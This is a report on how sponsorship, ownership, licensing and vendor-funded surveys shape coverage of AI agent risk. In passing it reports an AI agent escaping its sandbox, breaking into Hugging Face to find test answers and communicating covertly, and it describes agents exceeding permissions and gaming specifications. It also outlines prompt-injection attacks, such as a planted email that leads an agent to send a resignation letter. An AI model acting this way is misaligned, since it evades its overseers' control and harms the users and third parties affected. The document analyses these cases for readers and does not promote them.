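# How commercial incentives in AI media shape what practitioners believe about agent risk

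## Who pays for AI news, and what counts as agent risk

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. While a chatbot can describe flights to Lisbon, an agent can open the airline's website, choose a flight and pay for it. Agents have quickly become common, and safety practice has lagged. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes a field with a growing number of incidents and no standard way to prevent them.

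Practitioners, the people who build, buy, deploy or secure AI systems for a living, have to judge these dangers. Much of what they read and hear about agents comes through newsletters, podcasts, company reports and social media, and somebody pays for nearly all of it. The payer is often a vendor (a company that sells AI systems or products to secure them), and so has a stake in how dangerous agents seem.

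### What an agent is, and how it can do harm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gave a more technical definition. It defines an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that gives the model tools, such as an email account, a company database or a web browser, and some discretion in using them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that in the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, a browser the company launched in October 2025, the model views pages, clicks and types just as the user would. An agent's mistake can therefore be an action, such as a payment, while a chatbot's mistake is only bad text.

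Agent risk is harm from an agent's own unwanted actions, from attackers who hijack it, or from people who use it to attack others.

An agent can go against its user's wishes even when no one is attacking it. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, which summarises many filings to NIST, includes an example from Docusign, the electronic-signature company, in which a $1 million renewal goes through without a checkpoint for human approval. The model may have misread its instructions, or it may have satisfied their wording while defeating their purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. A much more serious case, and a real one, came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Kyle Paoletta, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents*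 (2026), calls this the first wake-up call about AI for many Americans.

Hijacking usually works through text. A language model takes in its user's request and the page or email it is reading as one stream of words, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from quoted text. Planting instructions in that stream is called prompt injection. In an OpenAI demonstration recounted by CyberScoop, an attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the agent. Later the user wants help with an out-of-office message. While working on it, the agent comes across the planted email, obeys it, and sends the user's boss a resignation letter. Fortune (2025) also describes commands on a web page that an AI system can read but a human reader cannot see.

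Misuse is a different kind of risk, because the agent does exactly what its user wants. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has documented people using Claude to write malware and harvest login credentials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It also cites a competition in which one agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

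These distinctions matter for anyone reading a headline figure about "agent incidents", because the remedies differ. Tighter permissions limit the damage from an agent that makes mistakes or is hijacked, but they don't stop a criminal from running an agent on their own computer. Definitions also vary. NIST asked for comments on hijacking and on models that misbehave unprompted, but told respondents to leave out the use of agents for cyberattacks.

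### The channels and who funds them

Advertising pays for many of the newsletters. The Rundown AI says its main newsletter has 2.1 million subscribers, and it tells advertisers that nearly half its readers are founders or executives and that 87% want to bring AI tools into their work. Advertisers supply bullet points, and the newsletter's own editorial team turns them into sponsored content, which is paid material that resembles the editorial matter around it. The same readers have seen advertising for AI tools and for products that protect against AI's risks. For example, Microsoft took over a whole issue to promote a feature of its Copilot assistant, and Cisco took over another to promote AI Defense, a product that secures AI systems.

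Outlets that sell subscriptions depend on their readers for income, but seldom for all of it. The Financial Times sends its newsletter The AI Shift to premium subscribers (Roush, 2025, *FT is launching an AI newsletter*). The Information, a technology news site, sells "brand partnerships" and partner content as well as subscriptions. Even one-person publications mix their sources of income. The developer Simon Willison (2026), whose blog many programmers read for AI security news, began selling a weekly sponsor's banner in February 2026 and promised never to write content in exchange for sponsorship. The banner in his announcement advertised Teleport with the slogan "Secure, Govern, and Operate AI at Engineering Scale". Willison also charges readers $10 a month to receive a newsletter a month before everyone else.

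Companies also pay for research. In a commissioned survey, a company pays and another body often runs and publishes the work, and others can then repeat the numbers without saying who paid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey on business AI development by the polling firm Morning Consult and IBM, which sells AI to businesses. Bengio and colleagues mark it with an asterisk, which they use for work that an AI company published or that has mostly company-affiliated authors. A newsletter or slide deck that repeats a number from such a survey may leave out the asterisk.

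AI companies also pay creators, people who earn money from an audience on YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn, X or a similar platform. Google and Microsoft have paid some of them between $400,000 and $600,000 for campaigns lasting several months, according to CNBC's sources, cited in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). Those payments are at the top of the market. Megan Lieu, a business influencer whose biggest sponsor has been Anthropic, put her largest contracts at around $30,000, Aftermath reports. Regulators call such a payment a material connection, which roughly means a tie that could change how much weight an audience gives an endorsement.

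Some AI companies and investors own media channels. OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, in April 2026. It promised the show editorial independence and placed it inside the company's strategy organisation (OpenAI, 2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI startups, produces its own podcast.

Foundations fund much of the research that is presented as independent. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the study by Strauss and colleagues, who are themselves outside researchers and recommend giving outside researchers more access to companies' data. Funding can bias a field even when every scientist in it is honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company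 funds scientists who already lean its way and then leaves them alone. The paper's examples are all companies, but a foundation worried about AI could create the opposite bias in the same way.

### Incentives that point different ways

Money does not consistently push views of agent risk towards either complacency or panic. The responses to NIST's request for comments illustrate this well because everyone was answering the same questions. Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 930 submissions, of which the Technology Policy Institute judged a little over 80 to be substantive. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". Elastic, which sells monitoring tools, proposed a security centre that learns how agents normally behave and isolates suspicious ones. Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance, and one included a forecast of $450–650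 billion in annual revenue by 2030.

Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among commenters that security worries hold back the adoption of agents. For a company that sells agents, those worries mean lost sales. AI companies spend money to reduce them. Angelo (2026), in *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists*, describes the salaries offered to people who will defend AI to a sceptical public. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), filed by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, opens with the importance of "building trust in AI agents".

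The same worry creates demand for companies that sell agent security. After the Hugging Face break-in, the TBPN host Jordi Hays said on air, "Anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem." But customers too frightened to use agents have no need to secure them. A security vendor's ideal message is probably that agents are coming and are dangerous, but that the right purchase makes the danger manageable. Large firms such as Microsoft sell both agents and security, so they can gain whether customers are enthusiastic or worried.

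Campaign groups benefit from anything that supports the policies they want. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, told NIST that the dangers it listed were "not speculative concerns". It added that solving them would make businesses more willing to adopt agents, which vendors also argue. People who oppose regulation have an incentive to make warnings look foolish.

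Any outlet also gains from attention, whether its coverage raises fears about AI or dismisses them. In September 2026 *All-In*, a podcast by four venture capitalists who favour rapid, unregulated AI development, released an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" Either half of that title could draw listeners, and each download counts the same. Moderation can be a selling point too. The journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose launched a podcast in October 2026 on a promise of "AI realism", saying that the views of both sceptics and enthusiasts reflect self-interest, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). They may well be right, but they also use this claim to advertise the show.

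### Four ways the picture can go wrong

*Exaggeration* is claiming a bigger number, a worse harm, or more certainty than the evidence supports. It is the easiest distortion to catch because a reader can compare the claim with the data, if the data has been published.

*Playing down* is claiming less than the evidence supports, or not disclosing the evidence. It is much harder to catch because the company often holds the evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to asbestos firms, and to Meta staff who told the US Congress that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Strauss and colleagues argue that AI companies, which are best placed to see what goes wrong with deployed systems, similarly have economic and reputational reasons to understate it.

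*Selective reporting* can mislead without a false statement. Meta has published findings that Facebook helps people grieve, improves well-being and mobilises voters. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each may be true but object to what is missing. Researchers can also be selective in their statistical standards. A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, so a lower threshold is a stricter test. Meta's researchers accepted p < 0.1 in one study of benefits to well-being. A collaboration on possible harms to the 2020 election found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform, with p = 0.015. Correcting for the number of comparisons raised the p-value to 0.076, above the conventional limit of 0.05, so the collaboration reported no significant effect. The result would have passed the threshold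 used in the well-being study. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, but it is a problem when applied only to harms.

*Crowding out* happens when attention to one danger leaves less for the others. Tobacco companies promoted real research on asbestos and lung cancer because it drew attention away from cigarettes. Strauss and colleagues sorted 1,178 AI papers on safety and reliability and found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes areas of real-world use, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. They blame commercial incentives, but the figure for universities was 6%, so profit is probably not the whole explanation.

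The way a question is worded can also crowd out some risks. The Technology Policy Institute reports that prompt injection was the consensus top threat in the filings to NIST. But NIST's request had named prompt injection and excluded cyberattacks by people using agents, so the filings cannot show how practitioners would rank the two threats.

### A biased source and a false claim

An interested party can still be right. Elastic and the security firm CrowdStrike told NIST that a model's own defences against prompt injection are not enough, and that agents need a fixed layer of control outside the model. Security firms have a commercial reason to say this. But Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, and the Frontier Model Forum argued the same, and two policy research groups cited tests in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past them more than 90% of the time. A vendor's motive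 matters little when parties with opposed interests agree and test results support them.

A reader can roughly judge how much weight a claim deserves by comparing how likely the source would be to make it if it were true with how likely if it were false. To use invented numbers, suppose a security vendor would announce a crisis 90% of the time when there is one and 80% of the time when there isn't. A reader who starts at even odds should then move only to about 53%. The announcement is almost no evidence of a crisis, though it may still be true. Now suppose a company that sells agents would admit to a serious flaw 30% of the time when it exists and 3% of the time when it doesn't. A reader who again starts at even odds should move to about 91%.

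OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune reported. This is stronger evidence than the same statement from a firm selling protection. But it was also partly promotional, because it appeared in a post about how hard OpenAI was working on the problem.

How much a funder's interest matters also depends on whether others can check the claim. Brave, a browser company, disclosed a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's rival browser. Brave had an obvious interest, but other researchers can repeat a demonstration like that. Nobody can repeat a survey whose questions and sample remain private, so readers have to trust whoever paid for it.

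People in the industry also mix up the two issues. The *All-In* episode was a response to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. David Sacks, one of the hosts, asked what new evidence Coxon had offered, which was a fair question regardless of Sacks's investments in technology. The hosts then discussed whether Coxon was part of a plot, which, even if true, would have had no bearing on whether his warning was right.

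## Sponsored AI newsletters, and the talk show OpenAI bought

A free AI newsletter attracts readers who might buy AI tools, then sells companies a few lines of advertising in each email. Trade magazines have worked much the same way for over a century. But the advertisers in an AI newsletter mostly sell the technology it reports on, and many of its readers read it to find something to buy.

### How a free newsletter earns its money

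A newsletter usually begins by spending money on ads to find readers. Superhuman AI, a newsletter for business users that the brothers Zain and Awais Kahn founded, buys ads on Meta's platforms and in other newsletters. Zippel (2025) reports that it gains 5,000 to 10,000 subscribers a month through the advertising network of beehiiv, a newsletter software company. The company published Zippel's case study, *How Superhuman AI Acquires Up to 10,000 Subscribers Monthly Through Newsletter Ads*, to sell the service. Superhuman pays only when someone clicks, and its spending can be advertising income for other newsletters.

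The Rundown AI has grown quickly too. An earlier version of its advertising page listed 1.35 million subscribers for the main newsletter, compared with 2.1 million now. The company tells advertisers that about 8,000 more join every day. At that pace it would gain its entire current readership in under nine months, so either the growth is recent or many of the newcomers don't stay. Its other figures also need some care, because it claims 2.1 million "daily active readers" but reports an open rate of 54.8% and tells advertisers to expect 900,000 to a million views.

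The newsletter then sells those views in slots. The Rundown's main ad sits at the top of the email under the words "Together with", with an image and 400 characters of text, roughly 65 words. Advertisers can expect 2,000 to 4,000 clicks from it, and slightly fewer from a second ad in the middle of the email. A Sunday "takeover", in which one company has the whole issue, gets 25,000 to 50,000 clicks from about the same number of views. The extra clicks may come only from the additional links that fit in a whole email, but perhaps some readers also treat the takeover as an ordinary issue.

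TLDR runs a similar business for a more technical audience. It publishes 14 newsletters for people who work in technology, including TLDR AI, which goes to machine learning engineers and researchers. TLDR's *Reach over 8 million tech professionals* offers advertisers up to 100 words at the top of an issue, 50 in the middle or a 30-word "quick link" at the bottom, and limits each issue to three advertisers.

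Some ads use the same format as the newsletter's own articles. Dupple, a rival newsletter publisher, reports in *Best AI Newsletters to Advertise In (2026)* (2026) that Superhuman sells a primary ad, a "spotlight", a "featured tool" and a sponsored tutorial. An older Superhuman price list offered one place in its "5 AI Tools of the Day" for $2,499, so one of the five tools recommended to readers would have been a paid placement.

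For agents, the tutorial is probably the most important of these formats. It teaches people to connect a product to their work, and they decide what the agent may read and do during that setup. A sponsor has little reason to use any of the tutorial to explain what happens when the agent opens a malicious email.

Many publishers also earn commissions from affiliate links when a reader clicks through to a partner or buys something, and some sell courses. According to the Pixel Envy blog post *The Paid A.I. Hype Guys*, The Rundown's "university" charged $50 for a course or $999.99 a year for everything. Some lessons covered tools, such as Gamma and Zapier, whose makers had sponsored the newsletter, so a company could reach the same reader through an ad and then through a lesson the reader had paid for.

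The blog post responded to a spring 2025 Financial Times article by Siddharth Venkataramakrishnan, which called these newsletters "slopaganda". Venkataramakrishnan picked The Rundown and Superhuman because their ads kept appearing on X. Each claimed more than a million subscribers, while the Financial Times had 1.6 million across all its newsletters. In the extract in beSpacific's *AI hype is drowning in slopaganda*, Venkataramakrishnan complains that the newsletters replace scepticism with "techno-euphoria". Pixel Envy added the names of recent sponsors: HubSpot, Sana and Writer for both newsletters, and Salesforce for The Rundown.

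Venkataramakrishnan also argued that AI companies' support for such newsletters suggests "the emperor has no clothes". This doesn't follow, because companies advertise good products as well as bad ones. The complaint that the newsletters lack scepticism is more plausible, but it is one critic's impression, and the critic's employer competes with them for readers.

### What a slot costs

The largest newsletters tend to quote prices privately, but Ben's Bites, a twice-weekly newsletter for founders and other people who build with AI, has published a full list. So has the much smaller What's Brewing in AI, whose rates appear in *Media Kit* (Dario, 2026). The table shows the cost per thousand subscribers, based on each newsletter's own subscriber count, and the cost per thousand opens, based on that count times its open rate.

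| Newsletter and slot | List price | Per 1,000 subscribers | Per 1,000 opened emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's Bites, primary | $3,500 | $23 | $63 |
| Ben's Bites, secondary | $2,800 | $19 | $50 |
| Ben's Bites, top tools | $2,000 | $13 | $36 |
| What's Brewing in AI, main | $399 | $20 | $64 |
| What's Brewing in AI, secondary | $179 | $9 | $29 |
| What's Brewing in AI, takeover | $1,900 | $95 | $306 |

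The top ad slots in the two newsletters cost almost the same per opened email, although one claims more than seven times as many subscribers as the other. These per-email prices depend on the publishers' own numbers, which can be imprecise. Ben's Bites claims over 150,000 subscribers and a 37% open rate on its sponsor page, but Dupple found 120,000 and 31% in the newsletter's media kit for late 2026. On the lower figures, the primary slot costs about $95 per thousand opened emails, about 50% more than on the sponsor page's figures.

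If Ben's Bites sold one of each slot in every issue at full price, it would earn $8,300 an issue, or about $860,000 a year. If every buyer took the largest discount, it would earn about $690,000 a year. Superhuman is bigger. It was bringing in six figures a month in 2024, according to The Tilt, a publication for creators. To reach that level, Superhuman hired salespeople to approach companies, and it writes the ads for its larger sponsors, according to Filip in *How Superhuman built the largest newsletter ads business in AI with Passionfroot*, another vendor's case study.

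By these figures, Ben's Bites would lose less than half a percent of its yearly income if a company declined to rebook a single primary slot. AI Insiders, a small daily newsletter, depends far more on each sponsor. Its editor, Alessandro Benigni, offers 65 ads over a year for $6,000 and wants only four or five sponsors in total, so losing one would cut the income from these deals by a fifth or a quarter. Even at The Rundown, repeat sponsors fill more than 80% of the ad calendar, so the sales staff have good reason to keep them happy.

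AI newsletters regularly run ads for products built for agents. Dario Chincha, who writes What's Brewing in AI, lists three such campaigns from 2026, for a scraping tool, a voice service and a service that gives agents access to the web. Each ad drew between 60 and 74 clicks, or roughly $5 to $7 a click at list price. A company can also buy a takeover, in which Chincha tries its product and reviews it. Security companies advertise in the larger newsletters. Superhuman's past sponsors include the login company Okta, according to BuySellAds' *Superhuman AI*, a listing for advertisers.

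### The July break-in as an illustration

Publications with several kinds of funding covered the July 2026 agent incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The three below are only examples, so they can't show how sponsored outlets usually behave.

The security podcast Risky Business titled an episode *OpenAI's Skynet moment* and said in the summary that OpenAI's agents "went rogue". The episode was "brought to you by Push Security", and a Push employee came on to discuss phishing, the use of fake messages to steal access to accounts, and what companies like Push do about it. The sponsorship was clearly labelled and the sponsor's topic was separate from the agent story, but listeners heard about an alarming attack and a security product in the same programme.

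Ticong (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, on the technology news site eWeek, that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted records of what the agents had done and $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. In a notice above the article, eWeek said that it might earn money from links to its partners and that its content was editorially independent.

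Casey Newton, who runs the newsletter Platformer, used the incident to criticise people who deny that AI is dangerous. According to StationLM, a site that summarises podcasts, Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. A reader would want to know about that connection even though no advertiser was involved.

None of the three hid the danger. An agent's attack on a well-known company is news, and an editor who ignored it would look foolish. Commercial pressure would more likely show up in routine coverage, such as an article that describes a new agent's abilities but omits the damage it could do.

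### Do advertisers change coverage?

No published study appears to have measured this for AI newsletters, but economists have measured it elsewhere, and two of their studies are especially useful.

In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz compared how much each mutual fund company had recently advertised in a publication with how often that publication recommended its funds. Good funds might both advertise more and deserve more praise, so the economists controlled for the funds' characteristics, their past mentions and the company's total advertising. Past advertising was associated with more recommendations in all three personal finance magazines they studied, but not in the two national newspapers.

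Recommendations brought money into the funds but did not predict better returns. Reuter and Zitzewitz worked out which funds the magazines would probably have recommended without the bias, and those funds performed about as well as the ones they did recommend. So the magazines seem to have favoured their advertisers without costing readers much.

In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante and colleagues studied a higher-stakes case, American newspapers' coverage of safety recalls by car makers. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. Competition with other newspapers for readers reduced this bias, while competition with online platforms for advertising increased it. The economists also found suggestive evidence that less coverage led to more road deaths.

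AI newsletters are more like the finance magazines than the national newspapers, because most of their advertisers come from the field they cover. That is a reason to expect some bias, but we can't estimate how much from this comparison alone.

The comparison has another, less obvious limit. Both studies detect favouritism by comparing companies that advertise a lot with companies that advertise less, so they would find nothing if every advertiser wanted the same thing and the publication gave it to all of them. The Rundown has sold takeovers to Microsoft, Meta, Google and Cisco. These companies compete, so the newsletter can probably risk annoying one of them. But they all want businesses to adopt AI, and no rival advertiser is paying for the opposite message. Security companies come closest, but they too want customers to adopt agents and then protect them.

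Readers may want the same coverage that advertisers want. The Rundown tells advertisers that 48% of its readers find new AI tools and products the most interesting part of the newsletter. An editor who serves those readers will write mostly about new tools, even without pressure from sponsors. The economists could separate the influence of readers from that of advertisers in coverage of car recalls because the two groups wanted different things, but this would be much harder to do with coverage of AI tools.

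Publishers reply that they keep sales and editing apart. TLDR has separate teams for writing ads and editing news, although the ad team's job is to match the news team's voice. The separation is weaker at The Rundown, which lets its editorial staff work on sponsors' copy. Even a strict separation doesn't remove every commercial interest. TLDR's *Reach AI buyers where they actually pay attention* lists an engineer at Adobe and Jacob Turner, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, among TLDR AI's editors. Turner probably knows more about agent risk than most journalists do, but the newsletter covers Anthropic's products.

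Subscriptions can replace much of the advertising money. Status, a newsletter about the media, charges $14.95 a month and was on track to pass $1 million a year, The Information reported. At that price, about 5,600 paying readers, less than 7% of its 85,000 subscribers, would bring in more than Ben's Bites would earn from selling every slot in the calculation above. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, has told readers it has "accepted no advertising dollars".

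A newsletter funded by subscriptions doesn't have to please advertisers, but it can lose readers by telling them things they don't want to hear. If they subscribed because they distrust AI companies, a reassuring article about agents could cost it money. Reader funding still seems better overall for reporting on agent risk, mainly because thousands of subscribers paying small amounts rarely all want the same conclusion. But it also puts the more careful reporting behind a paywall, while sponsored reporting stays free.

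### OpenAI buys TBPN

TBPN had a small but valuable audience. John Coogan and Jordi Hays, two entrepreneurs, launched the show in 2024 and broadcast live for three hours every weekday, in the style of a sports programme. About 70,000 people watched an average episode across all platforms, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*. Many viewers were founders and investors, and the guests included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

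Advertising funded TBPN. The show expected about $5 million from it in 2025 and was profitable without outside investors, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. Reports of its 2026 target differ, with Axios giving $15 million and The Decoder more than $30 million. Sponsors credited on its episode pages include the security company CrowdStrike, Cisco and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

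OpenAI announced its purchase of the talk show on April 2, 2026. It didn't disclose the price, but Semafor, citing other reports, put it in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Even $100 million would be 20 times the show's 2025 advertising revenue, or about $1,400 for each regular viewer. OpenAI was clearly not paying for the advertising business, which it soon arranged to close.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff in a message the company published that the usual approach to corporate communication "just doesn't apply to us" and that TBPN was one of the places where the real conversation about AI happened. Simo promised that the hosts would choose their own guests and make their own editorial decisions. The same message said the team would help with OpenAI's communications and marketing outside the show, so Coogan and Hays took on the job of improving the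 image of a company they also covered.

TBPN also reports to someone with a particular interest in that image, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane told Semafor that the agreement itself contains the commitment to editorial independence. That is stronger than a promise in a press release, though a contract can protect the choice of guests and still leave the owner in charge of budgets and jobs. On the day of the sale, Coogan told viewers, "We can say whatever we want because we're live". He also mentioned that he had known Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for about 13 years and that Altman had invested in Coogan's first company.

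Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the deal. Brown recounted in *TBPN's Lovable Underdog Era Ends*, published in The Information, that many journalists doubted the promise of independence, and some thought the hosts were too enthusiastic about the industry for it to matter. Axios questioned whether OpenAI's competitors would still come on the show. Others focused on OpenAI's motives. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had struggled with its public image for over a year, and The Decoder suggested that it might want to shape how people talk about AI.

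Altman wrote on X, "I don't expect them to go any easier on us." The fullest defence came from Hunt (2026), an executive at another company that owns media. In *OpenAI’s TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing*, Hunt argued that an audience doesn't care who pays, as long as people it trusts keep making something worth its time. In Hunt's view, ownership becomes irrelevant if the owner is committed to quality and hires people who know how to run media.

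Hunt runs media for HubSpot, a software company that bought the business newsletter The Hustle and several other properties. HubSpot also sponsors The Rundown and Superhuman, so it has an obvious reason to think this kind of ownership is harmless. But Hunt was frank about the aim, writing that HubSpot turns its audience's attention into sales and that OpenAI now sits closer to where people form their opinions. Those statements make the conflict of interest look more important, since an owner can influence an audience that trusts the hosts and ignores the owner. Hunt also conceded that advertising and branded content would make TBPN's independence hard to sustain.

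### How TBPN covered its owner's agents

The July break-in tested the promise. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that its models were responsible (Fortune, 2026). TBPN discussed the story the next day.

TBPN told its viewers about the Hugging Face break-in even though the story was embarrassing for OpenAI. According to a transcript in StationLM's *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science’s Golden Age* (2026), the hosts opened with an AI-generated joke song called "Regulate Me", about an inventor who begs Washington to step in, and then went straight to the break-in. One host explained that a cybersecurity test at OpenAI had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and had hacked Hugging Face to find the answers. The host also relayed the economist Alex Tabarrok's observation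 that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model because American models refused to help.

The hosts also argued about how serious the incident was. Their colleague Tyler said that OpenAI had told the model to look for exploits, so it was hardly hacking someone at random. A host replied that students may take a calculator into an exam but can't store the answers in it, and that the model had violated "the spirit of the test". The venture capitalist Bill Gurley had mocked the alarm, comparing it to telling a computer to hack something and being shocked when it does. The same host thought Gurley had missed the point, because nobody had told the model to attack Hugging Face.

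Other remarks on the show were gentler on its owner. During the discussion, the host said that AI products are "very cautious" by the time they leave testing, and gave the example of Codex, which had taken a long time and been very careful when asked to send a text message. But the host added that odd behaviour was "obviously a risk". Earlier, during a digression about calculators, another host had marvelled at how easily anyone can now build software with Codex. Viewers who came for news of an OpenAI safety failure also heard two favourable remarks about an OpenAI agent.

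Much of the debate was about what the prompt had said, and Tyler expected OpenAI to answer that in full reports within a week or two. But two days later, Fortune reported that AI executives outside the company were demanding more details, and Delangue publicly asked for the agents' records. TBPN returned to the subject on August 6, in an episode whose topics included the agents' covert communication, according to StationLM's *Hugging Face Security Breach by OpenAI Models*.

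This is fairly good evidence against the most basic fear, that OpenAI would keep bad news about itself off the show, but weak evidence about subtler influence. Coogan and Hays liked the technology industry before the sale, and they might have praised Codex in July even if they had stayed independent, especially if OpenAI was still a sponsor. A proper test would compare how much time and criticism the show gave to failures at OpenAI and at its rivals, before and after April 2. Even that might be inconclusive, because there have been only a few incidents as large as this one.

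### Owners and sponsors

A sponsor buys one slot at a time, and an editor who loses that sponsor can look for another, whereas an owner pays for everything. Since TBPN was giving up its advertising, its hosts would have no other income if they fell out with OpenAI. An owner could therefore put much more pressure on them than a sponsor could, although it may choose never to do so.

Ownership does remove some smaller pressures. A show that no longer sells ads doesn't have to please CrowdStrike or Cisco, and it has less reason to exaggerate a danger to attract a larger audience. Viewers can also correct for one owner's influence more easily than for that of a changing list of sponsors, provided they know who the owner is. People who find TBPN through a short clip on X may not know that OpenAI owns it.

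Sponsorship and ownership probably distort coverage in different ways. Sponsors who all sell AI push a newsletter towards enthusiasm about AI in general, while an owner has an interest in how one company looks next to its competitors. TBPN's viewers therefore have as much reason to be cautious about its coverage of a misbehaving Anthropic agent as about its coverage of a misbehaving OpenAI agent.

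### Licensing deals and grants

Larger news organisations also take money from AI companies, mostly by licensing their articles for use in AI products. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, probably in the same range as the price of TBPN. The Financial Times had signed with OpenAI a month earlier. The newspaper that revealed TBPN's finances and the one that mocked "slopaganda" therefore both have owners that count OpenAI as a customer, but both still published unflattering stories.

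A licence fee pays for articles regardless of how they portray OpenAI, and the contract usually lasts for years, so the payer has less leverage over next week's coverage than a sponsor does. That leverage grows when the contract comes up for renewal. Some publishers, such as The New York Times, have the opposite interest. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and would benefit if judges and the public thought badly of them.

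Grant funding can push coverage towards alarm. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and helps pay for them to work in newsrooms. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Tarbell says its funders have no influence over what the journalists write. OpenAI made much the same promise about TBPN, and both promises deserve the same scrutiny.

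An advantage of Tarbell's arrangement is that the newsroom edits the work and can refuse a story, and the funder owns neither the newsroom nor the work. But a funder can still tilt the coverage as a whole by paying for more reporters to cover the dangers of AI, much as industrial selection tilts research.

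## Surveys of AI agent incidents paid for by security vendors

Besides advertising alongside the news, a security vendor can pay for a survey and let journalists report the results. In early 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security and has many corporate members, announced four surveys about AI agents in under eleven weeks, each paid for by a different vendor.

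The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the first of the four surveys, for Strata Identity, on February 5. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reported Aembit's in March. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reported Zenity's in April, within a week of Token Security's, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced on April 21. All four resemble a survey that SailPoint (2025) published the previous May, with fieldwork by Dimensional Research.

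| Sponsor | What it sells | Fieldwork | Responses | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SailPoint | Control over the access of people, machines and agents | Not stated | 353 | 80% had seen agents take unintended actions |
| Strata Identity | Login and permission systems for people and agents | September and October 2025 | 285 | 84% doubted they could pass an audit of their agents |
| Zenity | Monitoring and control of agents as they work | September and November 2025 | 445 | 53% had seen agents exceed permissions, 47% had an incident |
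| Aembit | Identities and access control for agents | January 2026 | 228 | 68% couldn't clearly tell agents' actions from people's |
| Token Security | Discovery of agents and control of their access | January 2026 | 418 | 82% had found unknown agents, 65% had an incident |

The Alliance disclosed the same arrangement for each of its four surveys. The sponsor paid for the project and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who then analysed the data. IT and security professionals answered online. None of the announcements explains how the Alliance found these people or how many declined, and neither does the full Aembit report by Baron (2026), who leads the Alliance's research. If the invitations went mostly to people who already follow the Alliance's work, the respondents would be unusually security-minded.

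For SailPoint's survey, Dimensional Research invited people with security responsibilities at companies with at least 1,000 employees and paid them a small amount to take part. SailPoint didn't say who wrote the questions.

### How the headlines match the products

Four security vendors reported survey findings about problems that their own software addresses. Token, whose software finds the agents running in a company's systems, headlined its survey with the finding that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents. Aembit, whose software gives agents their own identities, headlined the finding that most organisations can't tell an agent's actions from a person's. Zenity, which monitors agents while they work, headlined agents going beyond their permissions. Strata, which adapts login systems to agents, found that only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their current systems could manage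 agents' identities.

The sponsors also drew conflicting lessons from research by the same non-profit, each citing it in support of its own remedy. Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, said in the announcement that "the risk lives in runtime", meaning in what agents do while running. Simko (2026) argued in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, a post on Token's blog, that monitoring behaviour tackles the problem at the wrong layer and that companies need to control agents' identities instead.

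A close match doesn't prove that a sponsor distorted the results. People who think a problem is serious often start companies to solve it, and they ask about that problem when they pay for a survey. But each sponsor helped choose the questions, so practitioners can't tell from the four headlines which weakness to fix first, just as they can't from the responses to NIST's request for comments.

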